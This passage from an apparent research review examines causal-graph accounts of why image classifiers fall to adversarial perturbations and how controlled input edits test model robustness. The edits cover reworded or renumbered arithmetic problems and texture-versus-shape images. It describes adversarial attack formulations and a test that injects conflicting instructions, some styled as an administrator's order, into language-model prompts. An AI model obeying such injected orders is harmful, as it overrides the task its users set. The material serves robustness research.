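E ← the permitted e that maximises ℓ(h(X + e; θ), Y),

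where h is the network and ℓ its loss. This captures the fact that the noise differs from image to image. It also gives a neat classification of attacks. Deleting the arrow from θ gives a black-box attack, for which the attacker does not know the network's parameters, and deleting the arrow from X gives a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images.

The explanation of vulnerability starts from the fact that X is a collider. Style and label are independent overall, but among images with a given X they can correlate, through the path S → X ← C → Y. Zhang, Gong and colleagues expand the probability of the label as

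P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) P(y | x, s), summed over every style s,

and do the same for perturbed images. A barely visible perturbation cannot change the style much, they argue, so the difference between natural and perturbed images must lie mainly in P(y | x, s), the association between label and style given the image. They conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely too much on this association.

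The association between style and label, given the image, disappears whenever the image fully reveals the content. Suppose content C and style S are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label equals the content. If the image is the single number C + S, as if tumour and stain both darkened a slide, then an image of 1 means that exactly one of the two is 1, so the style determines the label. If the image is instead 2C + S, each of its four possible values reveals the content, so P(y | x, s) = P(y | x) and the style adds no information about the label. People can usually name the object in a photograph, so the association ought to be weak for ordinary photographs, yet attacks on networks that classify them succeed almost every time.

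The expansion cannot single out style, because it holds for any variable substituted for s, including the weather on the day someone took the picture. Zhang, Gong and colleagues also write that a network could do well on the training set by fitting the association between label and style, even if it dropped the content. That is false on their own graph, where style is independent of content and therefore of the label, so a network using only style would do no better than chance. They cite an experiment in which networks trained on wrongly labelled images still classified natural images well, but the features those networks used must have carried information about the content.

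The graph also has no variable for the network's answer. P(y | x̃) describes the true labels of perturbed images, which may be clear even when the network is wrong. Suppose each image is a single number, with cats between 0 and 0.4 and dogs between 0.6 and 1. A network that answers "dog" above 0.42 makes no errors on natural images, but an attacker who can add 0.05 can move a cat from 0.39 to 0.44 and get the answer "dog". This error occurs because the network's boundary is too close to the cats, and it involves no style or spurious correlation.

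The argument works better when applied to what a network keeps of an image. Suppose an inner layer reduces each slide to its overall darkness, C + S, and discards the rest. When the darkness is 1, tumour and no tumour are equally likely. If heavy stains rise from 50% to 90% of slides, the probability of a tumour at that darkness falls from 50% to 10%. A network that learned the old odds would now be badly wrong because style and label are associated given what the network kept. This is a reasonable hypothesis about networks, but it does not follow from the graph. Testing it requires examining a network's inner layers to find out what they discard.

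### A confounder of image and answer

*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) attributes adversarial vulnerability to confounding. Its causal graph has the arrows C → X, C → Y and X → Y, where C is a pattern that tends to occur with certain labels. For example, images of the digit 1 contain many vertical edges, and a classifier might count those edges without learning the digit's overall shape. An attacker can then get another digit classified as a 1 by adding faint vertical edges, which is much easier than redrawing it.

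They measure the confounding effect as the difference between P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)). An attack that aims at the wrong answer ŷ is a search for the small δ that maximises

P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)),

on condition that the second term keeps the value it had for the clean image. In words, the attacker increases the misleading evidence for ŷ and leaves the genuine evidence alone.

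To illustrate this, Tang and colleagues made 10,000 training images of triangles, squares and circles, with small blocks of colour added. Each block had an 80% chance of being blue in triangle images, green in square images and red in circle images, and a 10% chance of being each of the other two colours. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks and hardly changed the shapes. Attacks on a network trained with their defence changed the shapes instead.

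This shows that attacks can exploit a planted correlation. It is weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, because the attacker could shift each colour value by up to 128 out of 255, sixteen times the usual limit for small photographs, and the changes were easy to see. The blocks also don't fit the graph very well. Their colours depend on the class, so the most natural graph has arrows from class to colour and from colour to image, but none from colour to class.

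### When observing an input and setting it come to the same thing

A more basic difficulty is that Tang and colleagues define Y as the prediction. Once training is over, a network's prediction depends on its input and on nothing else. If the network computes f, then observing the input x and setting it to x both give the output f(x), so

P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | do(X = x)).

The confounder C cannot make the two differ, because it affects the output only through the input. The quantity the attacker is supposed to maximise is therefore zero for every δ, even if the network adds its own random noise, provided that noise is independent of C. Worse, the condition attached to this quantity requires the prediction for x + δ to be the same as for x, which rules out adversarial examples.

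Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already distinguished the real features of an object from the values that someone feeds to a program. The values normally match the features, but an experimenter can make them differ. They treat these input values as causes of the program's output, f. The effect of setting some of the inputs is then the average of f with those inputs fixed and the others drawn from their usual distribution. If the experimenter sets all the inputs, the result is f(x).

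When only part of the input is given, conditioning and intervention can again give different results. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a program has two binary inputs and outputs the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. The output is therefore always 1 when the second input is observed to be 1. But if someone sets the second input to 1 and leaves the first alone, the output is 1 only half of the time, because the program ignores the second input. So do() is useful for asking how a network responds to one factor in an image, such as its background, but redundant when the whole image is given.

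Tang and colleagues' graph is easier to defend if Y is the true label. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same graph for text and state that Y is the class label. In their example, professional film reviewers use more jargon and are stricter, so jargon predicts a negative verdict. A network that relies on this correlation may classify a positive review as negative if someone adds jargon to it.

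Some invented numbers show how the two probabilities can now differ. Take a lukewarm review full of jargon. Suppose a professional who wrote it would have given the film a negative rating with probability 0.8, and an amateur with probability 0.4. Professionals write 20% of all reviews but 90% of those that read like this one. Then

P(negative | text) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76  
P(negative | do(text)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48.

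The second line is the adjustment formula, which reverses the conclusion. It works here because the text does not determine who wrote it. The confounders Tang and colleagues consider are local textures, small edges and faint shadows, which are part of the image. An image full of vertical edges never occurs with few vertical edges, so for such patterns the adjustment formula cannot give P(Y | do(X = x)) even in principle. Adjustment would require a confounder outside the image, such as the search term that brought a photograph into the dataset and also suggested its label.

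To avoid the problem, Zhao and colleagues add random noise to an encoded version of the text and treat that noise as the confounder. But noise that a program draws at random is not a common cause of a review and its rating. Their guarantee that small changes will not alter the classifier's answer depends on the amount of noise and how far an attacker can move the encoded text, and it would hold without a causal graph. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) again defines Y as the prediction and makes style the common cause of the prediction and the image, so the same objection applies.

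The original wording also makes sense as a statement about training. Patterns in the training data influence the parameters, and the parameters influence every later prediction, so there is a causal path from confounding in the training set to the network's output. This is surely what many people mean when they say that a network "learned a spurious correlation". Once the network is trained, however, its parameters are fixed, and conditioning on the input is still equivalent to setting it.

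### The label as cause, effect or neither

The differences between the graphs are easiest to see side by side.

| | Zhang, Zhang and Li | Zhang, Gong and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and image | Label is a cause of the image | Both are effects of content | Image is a cause of the label |
| What is spurious | Nothing in the basic graph | Link between label and style, given the image | Link between image and label through C |
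| What an attacker changes | M, such as position or rotation | The rule that determines the noise E | Faint patterns that go with other labels |
| Effect on the label of setting the image | None | None | Depends on the image |

The last row bears on Tang and colleagues' recommendation that a network learn the causal effect of the image on the label. In the other two graphs, setting the image leaves the label at its base rate, P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y), so a network that learned this effect perfectly would make predictions that don't depend on the image. The recommendation makes sense only if the image causes the label, as it does for annotated photographs but not for handwritten digits labelled by the writer's intention.

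The graphs also don't specify which features are genuine and which are spurious. The background of a photograph, which many people would consider spurious, may be either, depending on the class. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell a lot for some classes, but fell only a little or even rose for others. They call the background supportive where accuracy fell a lot and spurious elsewhere, and argue that a defence should not suppress it for every class.

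Their test measures how much the network depends on the background and whether that dependence helps on this particular set of images, but not whether it would help on others. For example, a network that recognised camels by the desert would lose accuracy if the desert were removed, so the test would count the desert as supportive, even though camels and deserts might not appear together in the next collection of photographs. Deciding whether a feature is content or style requires either images from other domains or a view about what defines the label.

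### Could one delete the causal language?

NeurIPS accepted *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) and published a meta-review that was favourable on balance. However, the meta-reviewer argued that one could remove all the causal notions, because do-calculus in this model was "nothing different from the usual conditioning", and that the model was never used for a true intervention or a counterfactual.

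The technical point is correct, and the paper concedes it. No arrow leads into M, so P(x, y | do(m = 0)) = P(x, y | m = 0). This is an instance of a do-calculus rule that lets conditioning replace an intervention if no path from the variable to the outcome starts with an arrow into the variable. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring feature importance, uses the same rule in another setting. In the individual reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer classed the model as a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates data from a label and hidden variables. The same reviewer noted that in results supplied during the review, two non-causal models did about as well on vertically shifted digits but worse under a gradient-based attack.

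But Zhang, Zhang and Li also drew versions of the graph in which Y causes M, or in which the two have a common cause, and in those versions do() cannot be removed. Suppose that 1s and 7s are equally common, and that 80% of the 7s are tilted but only 20% of the 1s. Then 80% of tilted digits are 7s, but if someone tilts every digit, only half of the tilted digits are 7s. Zhang, Zhang and Li use this reasoning to justify treating M and Y as independent even when they are correlated in the training data, because an attacker who sets M cuts the arrow from Y. A modeller using only conditional probabilities would have had no reason to make this assumption. They did not test this case. They describe their method as designed for manipulations that do not depend on the class, and leave the others for future work.

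The graph also contains two claims that no table of probabilities contains: modularity and the definition of a valid perturbation, which specifies what an attacker may change without changing the correct answer. Both claims can be false. They matter most for data that consist of separate measurements, to which Zhang, Zhang and Li extend their model. If the label is a disease, an attacker can alter a recorded symptom without changing the correct answer, because the symptom is an effect of the disease, but altering a cause, such as exposure to a toxin, may change whether the patient is ill. A symptom and a cause can predict the disease equally well, and only the direction of the arrows in the graph distinguishes them.

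On synthetic data of this kind, the model lost accuracy when deliberately given an incorrect graph that showed some effects of the label as independent causes of other effects. This shows that the structure matters, but not that it must be interpreted causally, since a purely statistical model with the wrong structure would also lose accuracy.

They make one claim in this part that is too strong. Let A be the causes of the label Y, X its effects, and C the other causes of X. Then

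P(y | a, x, c) = P(y | a) P(x | y, c) / Σ P(y′ | a) P(x | y′, c), summed over every label y′.

P(c) does not appear, so the best prediction stays the same if the values of C become more or less common. They present this as an advantage of their model over an ordinary network. However, an ordinary network that predicts Y from A, X and C is trained to approximate the same function on the left, which does not depend on P(c) either. Any advantage must come from better predictions for values of C that are rare or absent in the training data.

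What is worth keeping does not depend on whether the label comes before or after the image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* contains a sparer graph, in which a clean image X and an environment e together produce the altered image Xᵉ = G(X, e), and there is no arrow from e to the label. The accompanying assumption is that

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Yᵉ = y | Xᵉ = G(x, e))

for every environment e, where Yᵉ is the label in that environment. This has the main content of a valid perturbation without a theory of style or confounders. It also makes clear what would count as a violation, such as blurring an image until nobody could tell what it showed.

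### What a rival account would not predict

A graph that explains vulnerability should imply something that other explanations do not. The most useful rival explanation to compare it with is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable in synthetic settings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

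According to the graphs of Zhang, Gong and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, the vulnerability comes from the training data. Breaking the association between label and style or confounder in that data, for example by colouring the blocks at random, should therefore make the same kind of network much harder to fool. If superposition is the cause, the network should stay vulnerable even then, as long as it still has to fit as many features into as few dimensions. Giving the network more dimensions without changing the data should help if superposition is the cause, but the graphs give no reason to expect that it would. A perturbation that exploits a spurious correlation should also resemble something that accompanies the wrong label in the training images, like the edges of a 1, whereas one that exploits interference between features need not.

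Many adversarial examples fool several networks, but this does not help to choose between the two explanations. Networks trained on the same data can pick up the same spurious correlations, and Stevinson and colleagues offer interference as another possible cause. They describe their account as a complement to explanations based on data, and both mechanisms could well operate in one network.

The graph of Zhang, Zhang and Li leads to a different prediction. In that graph, failures come from values of M that were missing from training, so a network that has learned how M acts on images should handle new values of it, such as larger shifts, and what it has learned about the label should still apply unchanged. Superposition gives no particular reason to expect this.

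If spurious correlations cause both adversarial examples and failures in new domains, a defence against one should also help with the other. Earlier work found that adversarial training can make networks less robust to a change in the data distribution. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on this finding and identifies conditions, with smaller perturbations, under which this does not happen. These mixed results are hard to explain by a single common cause.

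Tang and colleagues can reply that they restrict C to fragile local patterns. They exclude meaningful patterns, such as a keyboard beside a monitor, because an attacker limited to small perturbations cannot add or erase a keyboard. But C then means little more than whatever a small perturbation can exploit. They accuse an earlier account of circular reasoning because it used adversarial examples to tell robust features from non-robust ones. To avoid the same charge, they would need a way to find C in ordinary photographs without first attacking a network.

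## Experiments on inputs: changing one factor at a time

A researcher can find out whether a network depends on a pattern by changing the pattern and watching the output, without attacking the network. This requires no access to the network's inner layers, so it works even on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

### Paired inputs

The researcher makes pairs of inputs that differ in only one factor, such as the names of the people in an arithmetic word problem. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this with problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems. In 341 pairs the names differ, and in 336 pairs the number format differs, such as "60%" in the first problem and "60 percent" in the second.

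Next comes a check on the correct answer, which must either stay the same or change in the intended way. *Fragile Reasoning* leaves out any pair in which the edit made the problem ambiguous. The network then answers both problems in each pair, and the researcher averages the differences:

effect on accuracy = (1/n) Σ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)], summed over all n pairs,

where xᵢ is an original input, xᵢ′ is its edited version, and s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because everything else in a pair is the same, the difficulty or topic of the problem cannot account for a difference. The day and night photographs, where blur varied along with darkness, offered no such assurance.

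Suppose that among 100 pairs, 10 answers go from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 3 points, although 17 answers changed between right and wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* would count only the 10 changes from right to wrong. A language model that picks its words partly at random would change some answers in both directions even if it answered the same problems twice. Researchers therefore turn the randomness off where they can, or measure how often answers change without any edit.

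### The causal effect of an input feature

A change to one input can have different effects depending on the other inputs. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, therefore average over the others, as Janzing and colleagues do, and subtract a baseline. They define the causal effect of setting input xᵢ to the value α as

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where y is the network's output and E is the average over the values that the other inputs take in the data. Their usual baseline is the average of the first term as α ranges evenly over all its possible values. A researcher with a meaningful reference value, such as a normal body temperature, can use the average output at that value instead.

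The choice of baseline can change both the size and the sign of a measured effect. For example, suppose a network multiplies two independent inputs, y = x₁x₂, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Under do(x₁ = 0.8), the output averages 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Over all values of x₁ it averages 0.25, so the effect relative to that average is 0.15. The effect is 0.4 relative to x₁ = 0 and −0.1 relative to x₁ = 1, and each of the three figures is correct for its baseline.

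An average can also hide an effect. Suppose a network outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ, and the second input is 1 half of the time. Flipping the first input always changes the output, but the output averages 0.5 whether the first input is set to 0 or 1, so the average effect is zero. Many studies therefore also report how often the output changes, regardless of direction.

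Computing the average from real examples is slow and noisy for networks with many inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore approximate it from the network's behaviour near the typical input, using its curvature there and how the inputs vary together.

### When one input causes another

Both methods assume that no input causes another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images. They argue that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours because they show the same object, but painting over one pixel does not change the next. The assumption is much less plausible for a table of facts about people.

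*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that predicts income from a person's socioeconomic status, education and job. Status affects education, and both affect the job. Changing only the status field measures the direct effect of status on the prediction. The total effect also includes the effect of the changes in education and job that a different status would have caused.

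Suppose status S is 0 or 1, education E equals S, and the network outputs 10S + 20E. Changing S from 0 to 1 while holding E at 0 raises the output by 10, which is the direct effect. Changing E from 0 to 1, as if S had changed, while holding S at 0 raises the output by 20, which is the indirect effect. If S changes and E follows, the output rises by 30, which is the total effect. Reddy and colleagues state that the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but under their definitions this holds only if the inputs do not interact. If the network instead computed S × E, the direct and indirect effects would both be 0 and the total effect would be 1.

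An ordinary network has no connections from one input to another, so it does not model the indirect part of an effect, in which changing one input changes others. Reddy and colleagues add connections between the inputs, following a causal graph that the researcher supplies, and train the network to reproduce the real dependencies. For robustness, which effect to measure depends on what might change. The direct effect describes what happens if someone mistypes or falsifies one field, while the total effect describes what happens if people's circumstances change.

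*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies this reasoning to single decisions. It looks for the smallest sets of inputs whose change would have altered the output, possibly with some other inputs held at their actual values. In its example, a loan applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network outputs a default risk of 0.66, and the bank classifies anyone at 0.5 or above as high risk.

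If someone switches negative cash flow to "no" and holds unsecured exposure at its actual value, the applicant becomes low risk. If exposure can change in response, it switches to "yes" and the applicant stays high risk. Better cash flow has the odd effect of creating an exposure because the equation for exposure has a noise term that reverses the usual rule for this applicant, and the noise stays the same when cash flow changes. The second result is therefore only as credible as that equation.

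The case study by Strobel and colleagues has a firmer basis, since they built the causal model from the regulations of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The network flags households whose benefits may contain errors. When they ignored the dependencies between inputs, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. The comparison covered only 11 cases, but it illustrates the general danger that editing one field can produce a household that the rules make impossible. The network's output for such a household explains nothing about real ones.

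### Wording, numbers and operations

Arithmetic word problems suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can compute the correct answer after every edit. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) start from problems such as "Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more." They divide each problem into the numbers N (here 12 and 13) and a text template T. The template contains the operations O (here addition) and the remaining wording S, such as the mention of trees.

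In their causal graph, the numbers N and the operations O determine the correct result G, which should determine the model's response R. The wanted paths are therefore N → G → R and O → G → R. The graph also has two unwanted arrows, S → R and N → R, through which the wording S or the particular numbers affect the response without going through G. For instance, a model might answer 100 + 100 correctly only because that sum is common in its training text.

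Stolfo and colleagues measured these effects with four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers, new result | 12 + 13 becomes 20 + 30 | Total effect of the numbers |
| New numbers, same result | 12 + 13 becomes 10 + 15 | Direct effect of the numbers |
| New template, different operation | Mark's trees become a subtraction story | Total effect of the text |
| New template, same operation | Mark's trees become another addition story | Direct effect of the wording |

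They could not change the operation without also changing some of the wording, so they inferred its influence by comparing the total effect of the text with the direct effect of the wording. If the model's answer changes far more often when the operation changes too, the operation must affect the answer.

A good model has a large total effect and a small direct effect. Neither is enough alone, since a model that answered "10" to everything would have a direct effect of zero. Stolfo and colleagues use the term "sensitivity" for a model's responsiveness to changes in the correct result. They tested 13 models on 437 two-number templates, with 500 pairs for each template.

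The smallest models, versions of GPT-2, responded little to any edit. Somewhat larger models responded more, but about equally whether or not the edit changed the correct result. The two measures of effect gave conflicting results for GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. By relative change in the probability of the correct result, the total effect of the numbers was about 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX. But the models' top answers changed almost as often after edits that preserved the correct result as after edits that changed it.

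Relative change can be very large when probabilities are tiny. If the probability of the correct result rises from 0.0001 to 0.05, the relative change is 499, but the model will probably still give a number other than the correct one. How often the answer changes is closer to what a user would notice.

The largest models, the 175-billion-parameter Davinci versions of GPT-3, did much better. For Davinci-003, the difference between total and direct effects was 84% for numbers and 76% for text. Its answer changed in 17% of pairs where the numbers changed but the correct answer stayed the same. But on problems with three numbers that figure rose to 87%, so the improvement did not extend far beyond the simplest problems.

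The models differ in their data and training methods as well as their size, so comparing them does not establish that size causes robustness. The cleanest comparison is within the LLaMA family, where the gap between total and direct effects grew between the 7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions. Size is not the only influence, because the smallest LLaMA had a gap of 9.0%, while GPT-NeoX, almost three times as large, had a gap of 5.2%. Training the smallest LLaMA further to follow instructions, which produced Alpaca, increased the gap only to 9.5%.

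The direct effect of wording also combines several factors. A new addition story may differ from Mark's trees in length, vocabulary and the order of the facts, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Nobody gives the model the correct result, so the arrow from G to R stands for the hypothesis that the model computes that result on the way to its answer. Testing this directly would require changing the model's internal values.

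### Newer models on reworded problems

Models have improved greatly since then. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four newer models on 100 GSM8K problems, edited at up to five levels of severity. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, weighted so that larger edits count for more.

| Model | Unedited | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences added | Conflicting instructions added |
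|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| phi4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

Rewording lowered each model's score by 1.5 to 4 points. Irrelevant sentences harmed only gpt-4o-mini, so robustness to one kind of edit is a poor guide to robustness to another. All four models did worse with conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions to text made to look like an administrator's order. Whether conflicting instructions are perturbations in the strict sense is debatable, because the right response to a prompt that contains both an arithmetic problem and an order to disregard it is less clear than the answer to the problem. Even the strongest of these models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

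Other recent tests also found modest losses from rewording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. *Magenta* (2026) applies the test to the 2026 AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 problems. Rewording reduced a 375-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90.0% to 86.7% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 80.0% to 70.0%. These losses amount to one problem and three problems, so they could easily be chance. When the same models worked with Magenta, a system that checks their reasoning with the proof-checking program Lean, both solved every problem in both versions.

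*FormInv* (2026) measures consistency across logically equivalent statements of the same theorem. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 86% of statements correctly but was consistent on only half of the theorems, while DeepSeek V3 had 96.4% accuracy and was consistent on 82%. Scores like these can arise even if a model is not especially sensitive to wording. If each theorem had five versions and errors fell on them at random, a model with 86% accuracy would get all five right for 0.86⁵ = 47% of theorems, and one with 96.4% accuracy for 83%. To show that wording matters, one would need to find that particular phrasings repeatedly cause errors.

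### Newer models on problems with new numbers

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) kept the structure of each problem and changed its numbers. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the edited version, she sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. A program recomputed each answer from a formula for the problem.

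Barker and colleagues found large losses in accuracy on GSM8K and very small ones on MAWPS, a collection of simpler problems that Stolfo and colleagues had also used. On the edited MAWPS problems, GPT-OSS scored 98.8%, Gemma4 98.3% and DeepSeek-R1 96.6%. On the edited GSM8K problems, the same models scored 87.8%, 74.2% and 80.6%. Barker and colleagues subtract these GSM8K scores from 100% and report drops of 12.2, 25.8 and 19.4 points.

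The starting point of 100% is the weak part of this calculation. Barker and colleagues edited only problems that GPT-OSS had originally solved, so 100% is the original score of GPT-OSS on them, not of the other two models. Gemma4 had solved 81.4% of the full set of original GSM8K problems, so it would probably have missed some of the selected ones even without edits. The opposite distortion appears on MAWPS, where Gemma4 scored higher on the edited problems than on the full original set (94.5%) because the selection had removed many hard ones. Even for GPT-OSS, the calculated drop may be overstated, since a model that answers a question correctly once, partly by luck, may fail if asked it again.

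Comparing each model's answers to the original and edited versions of the same problems would avoid this difficulty. The MAWPS result is good evidence that current models can handle new numbers in simple problems. The GSM8K result suggests a weakness in longer problems but does not establish how large it is.

New numbers can also make the problem itself harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that they alter the problem's mathematical constraints. A person who can add 20 and 30 but makes mistakes adding 278 and 467 still understands addition. Barker and colleagues tried to limit this added difficulty by making small changes and avoiding large numbers.

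### Texture against shape

A long dispute in vision research shows how much the choice of intervention can affect the conclusion. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, recognise objects mainly by shape or by surface texture. They first tested the networks on silhouettes and outline drawings, which have shapes but hardly any texture. The networks did much worse than people. This did not settle the question, because the networks had trained on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar style of image.

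Geirhos and colleagues then used a program that combines the content of one image with the style of another to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture pointed to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks had classified the source images correctly. People and networks chose among 16 classes, and the researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. ResNet-50 chose the shape in 22.1% and the texture in 77.9%. The other three networks also favoured texture, though AlexNet did so in only 57.1% of these answers.

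Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the combined images favoured texture over shape. The style program filled the whole picture, including the background, with the new texture, and also carried over colours and pieces of outline. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

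*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks' measured preference for shape rose when the conflicting texture covered only the object and not the background. The increase was about as large as the one engineers get by retraining networks on restyled images. The networks were the same in both tests, so the original score must partly depend on the test images.

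Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They disrupted overall shape by cutting images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The scores below are the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

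| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Their comparison between people and networks is persuasive because both saw the same edits, but the comparison between cues is weaker because the edits differed in strength. By their measurements, shuffling on the finer grid left 18% of the shape information and all of the texture, while the smoothing filter left 80% of the shape and 52% of the texture. A stronger filter that removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape might have reduced accuracy further.

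The two sets of results are compatible, as a toy network shows. Suppose its score for "cat" is 2t + s, where t is texture and s is shape. Each is +1 if the cue comes from a cat, −1 if it comes from an elephant, and 0 if it is missing. The network answers "cat" if the score is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. A cat with elephant skin scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the network answers "elephant" and appears to depend on texture. But an ordinary cat scores 1 with only its texture removed and 2 with only its shape removed, so the network still recognises it in either case.

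Both experiments change the texture, but they compare different settings. Geirhos and colleagues compared a cat's texture with an elephant's, while Burgert and colleagues compared a texture with a faint version of itself. The effect of texture depends on both settings, just as the effects in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' work depend on the baseline. The first experiment, a conflict test, is more relevant to camouflage or unusual surfaces, and the second, a removal test, is more relevant to blur, fog and poor cameras.

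A third approach is to present each cue alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested networks on the conflict images and let them choose from all their usual classes. On average the networks identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so for most images neither cue was clear. They also criticise scoring by ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

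Kim and colleagues made new images of pure shapes and pure textures, which people recognised much more consistently than the conflict images, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct class. On this scale, where 0.5 means no preference, the texture preference of ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The new figure could also change with a different selection of classes. Kim and colleagues chose ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, all easy for both people and networks to recognise.

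The claim that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture is therefore too strong, although several of them did follow texture when it conflicted with shape in one set of images. The cues that matter also depend on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most collections. On aerial and satellite images, weakening texture caused a substantial loss.

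### Edits that change too much

All these experiments rely on the assumption that an edit changes only the chosen factor. Shuffling pieces of an image disrupts its shape, but it also creates artificial straight edges where the pieces meet, and a network might fail because of those edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some modern training methods cut or mask images in similar ways. The modern ResNet-50's better score on shuffled images could therefore be partly due to training on similarly altered images.

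One way to check whether an edit's side effects caused a failure is to measure the properties that the edit should have preserved, as Burgert and colleagues did for shape and texture on 800 images. Another is to change the same factor by a second method with different side effects. Burgert and colleagues repeated their texture tests with an ordinary blur and their colour tests by swapping colour channels, and found similar patterns. If two edits share only the intended change and produce the same failure, side effects are a less likely explanation.

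People can also judge whether an edit worked. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement about texture was 0.29 for the conflict images and 0.80 for the new ones. If people cannot agree on what a texture shows, a network's answer to it is hard to interpret.

For text, researchers increasingly rely on language models for this check. Golsefid's program generated 5,673 edited problems, automatically tested whether they kept the original numbers and meaning, and rejected 1,200 of them. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test in which a strong model solves the original problem, a reworded version and a version with new numbers. The model's answer should stay the same after the rewording and change when the numbers change.

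Checking edited problems with a model takes little effort, but that model may share the weaknesses of the models under test. If it fails on a valid but awkwardly worded problem and researchers then discard the problem, they lose the kind of case they were looking for. If it accepts a faulty edit, they will count correct reasoning as an error. For Barker and colleagues, this second risk was probably greatest on GSM8K, where only 39% of the selected problems passed their checks, compared with 94% on MAWPS. Long problems often mention a quantity several times, and an edit that misses one mention makes the problem contradict itself.

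### Scenes with exact settings

Computer graphics can avoid many side effects. A rendering program computes an image from a description of a scene, in which the object's pose, the lighting and the background are separate settings. The program is in effect a structural causal model whose equations the researcher knows. To change a car's pose, the researcher changes one number and renders the scene again, leaving every other setting as it was.

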